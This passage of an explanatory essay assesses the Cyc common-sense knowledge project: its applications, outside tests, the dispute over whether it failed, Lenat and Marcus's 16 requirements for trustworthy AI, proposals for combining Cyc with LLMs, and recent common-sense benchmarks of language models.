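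Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic, for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them unreliable. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. In one case, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could, about ten steps later, interfere with the breakdown of bone and lead to early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient records. This is a good use for long chains of reasoning, because researchers can use the data to detect a bad one. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of Cyc's explanations passed the check.

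The other well-documented application is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008. According to Cycorp, it covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A specialist with light training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms, and analysts asked questions much as the Cleveland researchers did. Cyc could also generate possible attacks, not all of them plausible. *U.S. News & World Report* wrote in 2003 that one was an assault on Hoover Dam by 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives.

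Cycorp also built CycSecure, a program that looked for weaknesses in computer networks, and the emergency response team at US Strategic Command tried it. Cycorp's current hospital software is harder to judge because the available descriptions come from the company and there seem to be no independent results. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis noted that Cycorp's customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had been paying the bills for 30 years, but added that this is hard to interpret without knowing how they use the system. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on common-sense reasoning himself, so his doubts don't come from hostility to the goal.

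### Outside tests

Few outsiders have put questions to Cyc directly. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, did so briefly in 1994, and told Stanford Magazine that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as advertised. Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not that people die without food. One session can't measure a knowledge base of that size, and Cyc grew enormously afterwards. Still, a missing fact about food is more serious than one about chemistry, because the project had spent ten years collecting basic facts of this kind.

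Cyc did better in organised competitions. Stanford Magazine reported that Cyc easily won a Defense Department contest for intelligent databases in 1998, but gave no scores. In 2003 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for a trial called Project Halo. Cycorp and two competitors, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise, each had four months to encode about 70 pages of an Advanced Placement chemistry syllabus, which American pupils study for university credit. Their systems then had to answer exam questions the teams had not seen, and explain the answers.

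All three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate, according to *Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle* (2004), whose authors included Allen and several Cycorp employees. This was a respectable result for hand-written knowledge but weaker evidence for Cyc in particular, since the two competitors reached a similar level without two decades of common-sense assertions.

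Cyc is hard to evaluate partly because nobody has agreed on a fair test. Davis pointed out that Cyc, unlike a translation program, has no obvious task to be tested on. It is easy to check whether a sample of its assertions is true, and he expected nearly all of them to be. How much common sense is missing matters more, but there is no list of common sense to compare Cyc with. Davis suggested that Cycorp could choose its own task, such as ruling out impossible readings of a sentence. Lenat had used examples of this kind to justify the project. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Researchers later built a standard test from such pairs, the Winograd schema challenge. Cycorp doesn't appear to have published a score on it.

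For a time, outsiders could examine parts of Cyc. Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free version, in 2002, with about 60,000 assertions, or 4% of the total. By the last release in 2012 it had about 2 million, but most of them only placed things in categories. ResearchCyc, which researchers could license, had about 5 million. Neither included the inference engine's source code. If an experiment with one of these versions failed, the missing knowledge might have been in the full system, so the failure was weak evidence about Cyc as a whole.

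ResearchCyc allowed some independent study. In a 2010 paper, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran found that some microtheories lay 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and that even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to choose the right one. This matters for knowledge entry because every assertion must be assigned to a microtheory.

Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, a fragment of Cyc, in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking it for Cyc itself. The complaint was reasonable, but the company didn't replace OpenCyc with access to the full system. ResearchCyc disappeared in about 2019, apparently without an announcement, and outsiders have had no current version to test since then.

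### The dispute over whether Cyc failed

In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", objecting that it needed an endless supply of hand-written knowledge and couldn't develop on its own. Domingos thinks little of this kind of AI in general, but Davis wrote that many specialists in knowledge representation more or less agreed with him. They rarely used Cyc, and turned to sources such as Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet when they needed knowledge about the world.

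Liu reaches the same conclusion by comparing Cyc with Lenat's own predictions. Cyc didn't begin to learn by itself, and Liu argues that its known commercial uses were standard expert systems and data integration work of the kind that IBM or Oracle also sells. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, have said that programmers often wrote special procedures to get a project working while Lenat believed that Cyc had reasoned its way to the answer. They also praised Cycorp's technical achievements. Lenat himself said in 2018 that Cycorp was effectively "the last surviving large expert system company".

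Marcus has been more sympathetic, though he didn't call Cyc a success. In a 2015 article, he and Davis wrote that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had accomplished, because so little was public. In 2023, he and Lenat co-wrote a paper that presents Cyc as proof that a machine can reason with a very expressive logic at a useful speed. They also concede that Cyc is often too slow and handles English less well than a chatbot.

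Wolfram, who admired Lenat's ambition, recalled that in 2019 Lenat was still proposing to combine Cyc with the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha to solve the Winograd challenge. The proposal suggests that even Lenat didn't expect Cyc to solve the challenge alone.

Lenat argued that the work had been necessary and was largely complete. His forecasts are the weakest part of that defence, because he repeatedly predicted when Cyc would be able to sustain its own learning and was wrong each time. The commercial record is stronger, because Cycorp, a small company, sold the technology for decades without outside investors. But good engineers and a good expert-system toolkit could have been enough for that, and the published evidence doesn't show how much they contributed compared with the millions of common-sense assertions.

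## Lenat's case against machine learning alone, and the plan with Gary Marcus

Lenat wanted to combine Cyc with machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data, rather than use Cyc to replace it. In the 2018 webinar *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, he described statistics and logic as two sources of power for AI and complained that everyone else was working on statistics. He liked to compare machine learning to the right half of the brain, which recognises patterns quickly, and Cyc to the left half, which thinks slowly about causes and consequences. The comparison is imprecise as brain science, but it explains why he called each kind of AI only half the answer.

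Lenat's slides list six weaknesses of machine learning. It gives no explanations, makes mistakes that no person would make, and has trouble when there is little data. He thought it also did badly when experts disagreed, when several faults occurred at once, and when confirmation bias affected how it interpreted the evidence.

His example of working from little data was a wrong answer in algebra. When asked to solve 11x − 34 = 10, some students answer 213 instead of 4. Cyc could trace this to two misunderstandings. After adding 34 to both sides to get 11x = 44, the student subtracts 11 instead of dividing by it. The student also borrows in every subtraction, even when it isn't necessary. In 44 − 11, borrowing changes the 4 in the units column to 14 and the 4 in the tens column to 3. Subtracting 1 from each gives 13 and 2, which the student writes as 213. According to Lenat, Cyc predicted this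 answer before seeing it, and a teacher who knows the cause can correct it. A program that learned only from past answers would need examples of this rare mistake.

Lenat accepted that logic could be brittle too, failing badly outside familiar cases. The slides for his 2019 keynote in Chicago, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, have headings on the brittleness of both logical and statistical AI, and the program that diagnosed his car with measles was an expert system. He thought a broad base of common sense would cure the brittleness of logic, but he didn't think more data would cure that of statistics.

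### What text leaves out

Part of his reason was that people rarely write common sense down. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a web search finds more references to water flowing uphill than downhill. People use "uphill" as a metaphor for something unlikely, and nobody needs to be told that water flows downhill. Lenat and Marcus searched for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" and found tens of millions of pages on related questions, but none on that one.

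Lenat's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017) shows how much readers infer beyond what a text states. In one example, Fred is mad at Sam over a stolen lunch, and a later sentence is "Their teacher just sighed". Readers conclude that Fred and Sam are pupils in the same class, although the text mentions neither a school nor a class.

Some unstated knowledge is about what people believe. Lenat wrote about this in a July 2019 *Forbes* essay, "What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet", and used the play again in the Fridman interview. When Juliet drank the potion that made her seem dead, she expected Romeo to know she was alive when he heard the news, because a friar was supposed to have sent him a message. The message never reached him. To understand this, a reader has to separate what is true from what Juliet believes, and both from what she expects Romeo to believe.

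*Romeo and Juliet* is a poor test for a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. So many people have written about the play that an LLM could give the right answer without working anything out. ChatGPT still gave Lenat and Marcus contradictory answers, first that Romeo kills himself at the end, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

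Lenat and Marcus concluded more generally that LLMs learn to produce what is plausible, not necessarily what is correct. In one of their cases, a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article in a real journal by people who had published there, but the article didn't exist. In 2021 Lenat had described a similar failure in GPT-3, an earlier LLM. Given a story about someone plotting to poison another person, GPT-3 continued it with the plotter drinking the poison.

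How much such errors matter depends on the use. Lenat said that a search engine that was right 90% of the time would be fantastic, but that even a 1% error rate was unacceptable for driving or for a child's medical treatment. Rare events worried him most. A rubbish truck once burst open in front of his car, and he and his wife had a split second to choose which bags to drive over. They chose the ones from fast-food restaurants, which they expected to hold foam packaging and leftovers, over a large household bag that could have contained anything. Anyone who knows what people throw away can make that choice, though few drivers will ever face it.

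Lenat's last objection was that nobody can audit an answer that has no explicit reasoning behind it. He imagined asking a machine-learning system why it recommended an operation. The system gives "0.83" and, when asked for more detail, "0.831". That confidence score may be accurate, but a patient can't use it to find a mistaken premise.

Lenat's argument about unstated knowledge is the weakest of the three. Text can reflect a fact in many ways without ever stating it. For example, what people write about pumps, floods and leaking roofs reflects the fact that water flows downhill. Lenat's example was about counting search results, a much cruder method than training an LLM on the same pages. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want more hand-curated knowledge in AI, accept that LLMs hold enormous amounts of knowledge implicitly, but object that nobody can guarantee when a model will use it. That objection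 is close to Lenat's other two arguments, which would apply even if an LLM had learned all of common sense.

### Sixteen requirements

The 2023 paper came out of a much larger project that Lenat and Marcus never finished. In a tribute written just after Lenat's death, Marcus recalled that they had drafted nearly 40,000 words on what Lenat had learned from Cyc, including what he wished he had done differently. When Lenat became ill, he wrote a shorter paper, which Marcus helped to polish as a self-described "junior partner". It appeared on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat died.

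The paper lists 16 capabilities, in five groups, that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences.

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deduction; induction (generalising from cases); analogy; abduction (finding the best explanation); revising conclusions; weighing arguments for and against |
| Language and context | Telling "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother"; handling beliefs, hopes and plans; contexts; enough language, perception and movement for the task |
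| Self-knowledge and explanation | Explaining answers; modelling itself and the people it deals with; knowing how reliable its own knowledge is |
| Ethics | Explicit principles that the people affected can inspect |
| Speed and breadth | Answering fast enough; broad and deep knowledge |

Explanation is first on Lenat and Marcus's list. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic premises, and every premise should have a known source. They concede that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but scientists expect it, and so do patients facing a serious decision.

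A trustworthy system also has to account for the limits of its knowledge, so that it doesn't present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer. It should revise a conclusion when new information overturns it. In critical uses, it may also have to retract the old answer by contacting people who relied on it, such as a doctor who has already acted on a diagnosis.

On many questions, good arguments support different answers. In the 2018 webinar, Lenat asked whether the Basque separatist group ETA had carried out the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. ETA was responsible for 75% of terrorist attacks in Spain over the previous 30 years, and it often struck near elections. But it usually gave a warning if an attack would kill many civilians, and no warning came before these bombings. ETA also denied responsibility, and it had never been known to issue a false denial. The bombers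 were Islamist militants, so the 75% figure suggested the wrong group. But Lenat was using the case long after the answer was known, and his slides list the arguments without showing how Cyc would have ranked them.

The ethical requirement is a core of principles, such as not lying and not causing harm. These can conflict, as when a doctor causes pain by putting a dislocated shoulder back in place. Lenat and Marcus didn't expect universal agreement on the principles, so they proposed different versions for different contexts, each inheriting from more general ones. One of the few rules that should never change is that everyone affected can inspect the system's current ethics. Inspection would let people object to a bad principle, but it wouldn't ensure that the system applied its principles correctly.

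Lenat and Marcus give no test or pass mark for any of the 16 requirements. They write that LLMs struggle with most of them and that Cycorp has engineering solutions for all of them, but they support both claims with examples rather than scores. The examples for LLMs are mostly individual mistakes, which show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. For Cyc, Lenat and Marcus discuss deduction, expressive language, contexts, exceptions, competing arguments, explanation, speed and knowledge, but they don't show how it handles analogy or ethics, or how it models the person it is talking to.

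### Five ways to join Cyc to an LLM

Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc and LLMs could make up for each other's weaknesses, and they proposed five ways of combining them. The most direct is to use Cyc to check an LLM's output, treating a claim as suspect if no logical argument supports it. An LLM can also be used to check Cyc, because a conclusion that matches almost nothing anyone has written is suspect too.

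Checking works best where the rules are exact. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, and researchers already pair LLMs with such programs. Everyday claims are harder to check because they must first be translated correctly into CycL, and Cyc may find no argument for a claim only because it lacks an assertion. Common sense would not have exposed the doctor's nonexistent article either, since nothing about it was implausible. Cyc would have had to look the article up in a catalogue, which an LLM connected to the same catalogue could do without Cyc.

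Lenat and Marcus also suggested using Cyc to produce training data for future LLMs. It would derive millions or billions of statements that are true by default but that people never bother to write down, for example that people believe cats can breathe. If Cyc understood English better, it might also remove false statements from the training text, or correct them by adding the context in which they hold. But a false general rule could generate thousands of false statements, as the rule about the language of Vitoria would if Cyc applied it to every resident. Cycorp's staff checked new assertions by hand, but reviewers couldn't do that for billions of derived statements.

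Another proposal uses the LLM to translate English into CycL, so that Cyc can grow without people writing every assertion. Lenat and Marcus tried this with GPT-3, asking it to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date in 2022. At first glance the result amazed the Cyc team, with its nested parentheses, variables and plausible relation names. But its last clause was `(touched ?object ?date)`, which meant that the date had touched the blue object. The translation also left out "you", and several relations had the wrong name or number of arguments.

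Lenat and Marcus thought that even this garbled version might help, because repairing it could be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. They also planned to improve the translations by using Cyc's existing ability to turn its own assertions into English. An LLM would translate that English back into CycL, with the original assertion serving as the correct answer. Repeating this over millions of assertions would give the LLM many worked examples with little effort. The examples would all be in Cyc's somewhat stilted English, though, so the LLM might still have trouble with the way people normally write.

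This one sentence is the paper's only test of an LLM writing CycL. GPT-3 was three years old in 2023, so its mistakes are weak evidence about later models. Its nearly correct output is equally weak evidence that the plan would work, because Lenat and Marcus don't report whether Cyc could repair it.

If translation worked, Cyc could extend a conversation by inferring what follows from the last few things said and passing its conclusions to the LLM to put into natural English. For example, if a user mentioned that the president was flying into town tomorrow, Cyc could infer that the user may need to change a planned route, even if nobody had mentioned traffic.

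Finally, Cyc could provide explanations with sources. Lenat and Marcus modeled this on the genome project, in which Cyc looked for causal chains behind statistical correlations. Cyc would similarly look for an argument supporting an answer the LLM had already given. A user could check each step and its source, which is valuable in medicine. But the argument would explain why the answer might be true, not how the LLM arrived at it. If the LLM had used a bad shortcut that happened to give the right answer, Cyc's explanation would hide the fault.

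All five remained proposals. Lenat and Marcus ran no experiment comparing an LLM alone with the same LLM connected to Cyc.

### Alternatives to Cyc

Marcus didn't expect Cyc to become a ready-made replacement for LLMs. In his tribute, he compared common sense to a mountain and wrote that Lenat had chosen the right mountain to cross, but that others would need a different path. Wolfram, who never managed to use Cyc, thought the experiment had shown the need for frameworks that go beyond logic.

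*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes s(CASP), an open-source reasoner, as an alternative that keeps the logic but does without Cyc's 1,100 modules. It starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that would support an answer, so the proof also serves as the explanation. Its rules can have exceptions, and one set of rules can have several consistent solutions, or "worlds". For example, Nemo the cartoon fish can talk in one world but not in another, much as Cyc's Jedi exist only in the Star Wars microtheory.

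Tudor and colleagues add two requirements to the original 16. A trustworthy system should detect inconsistencies, such as a person sitting and standing at the same time, and reason about several possible worlds. Detecting inconsistencies is useful in planning. For example, if someone in a chair has to switch on a light across the room, the system can work out that they must stand up first.

They also describe working combinations of an LLM and a logical reasoner. In a chatbot that recommends restaurants, the LLM turns the customer's words into logical statements. The reasoner, s(CASP), identifies missing information, such as the budget, then chooses a restaurant and explains the choice. This is a small version of what Lenat and Marcus had in mind, and it doesn't need Cyc. But restaurant recommendation is a narrow field with few rules, and expert systems already did well in such fields.

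Tudor and colleagues rate s(CASP) as fully meeting 17 of the 18 requirements, against seven for Cyc and four for deep learning, the family of methods that includes LLMs. These ratings are their own judgements, and Joaquin Arias, one of the researchers, helped create s(CASP). Some of the ratings are hard to defend. They fail Cyc on the requirement about kings and mothers because they treat it as being about missing information, although CycL expresses that distinction easily. They give s(CASP) full marks for broad knowledge because it can take in knowledge from data or an LLM, but it has no knowledge base comparable to Cyc's.

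Chaudhri and colleagues focus more on the knowledge than on the reasoner. Their proposal, which came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, is for modules of checked knowledge that an engineer could install as easily as a software library, with a source and a context for each piece. Robotics teams now build such knowledge separately for each project. The group would rather contributors agreed on shared conventions than argued over the ideal logical language, and it thinks LLMs might help write some of the knowledge. Coordination could be the main difficulty, because Cycorp's output fell when it tried larger teams, and an open community would be larger and more loosely organised.

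The proposal also returns to Lenat's 1995 question of how far users could get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense. "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically," he wrote. Chaudhri and colleagues consider it still open, but they list large advances in machine translation, speech understanding and grammar correction, which were among Cyc's original uses. Much of this progress came from neural networks and knowledge graphs. In 2018 Lenat was still listing language and speech understanding among the tasks that required a base of common sense like Cyc's, and for those tasks he greatly underestimated what programs could do without one.

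### Newer models and common sense

LLMs have also improved on common-sense questions, though they still make some of the mistakes Lenat complained about. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions meant to be trivial for adults. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. You have to drive, because the agency needs the car back. Another is whether to google troubleshooting steps when the internet is down.

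The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, was right 80.3% of the time. OpenAI's scores rose from 39.7% with GPT-4o to 70.7% with GPT-5.4, without a knowledge base like Cyc's. The eight models averaged only 40% on questions like the one about the rental car. Extra reasoning time added about three points overall but lowered the scores on some kinds of question.

Tang built the questions around known weaknesses of LLMs, so these scores don't measure everyday common sense in general. The test also had no formal human baseline. Newer models have come out since the test in March 2026, so the scores may understate what LLMs can now do.

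Reliability is closer to Lenat's concern than the average score. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 74% of the questions correctly on every run. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs, and the category scores fit that number. Ten runs would have been a harder test of consistency. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem. A model's answers can change greatly when a question is altered without changing its meaning, such as by reordering multiple-choice options or paraphrasing a moral dilemma.

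Tang explains the rental-car mistakes differently from Lenat. Tang thinks the models have the necessary knowledge, for example that a car must be at the garage for a mechanic to repair it, but fail to use it when a short distance suggests walking. If so, training LLMs on more true statements from Cyc might not help much. Using Cyc to check their answers might help more, since it could in principle infer that a car can't be returned while it is parked at home. Cyc would need a correct translation of the question and the right assertions about rental cars. Cycorp doesn't seem to have published such a test.
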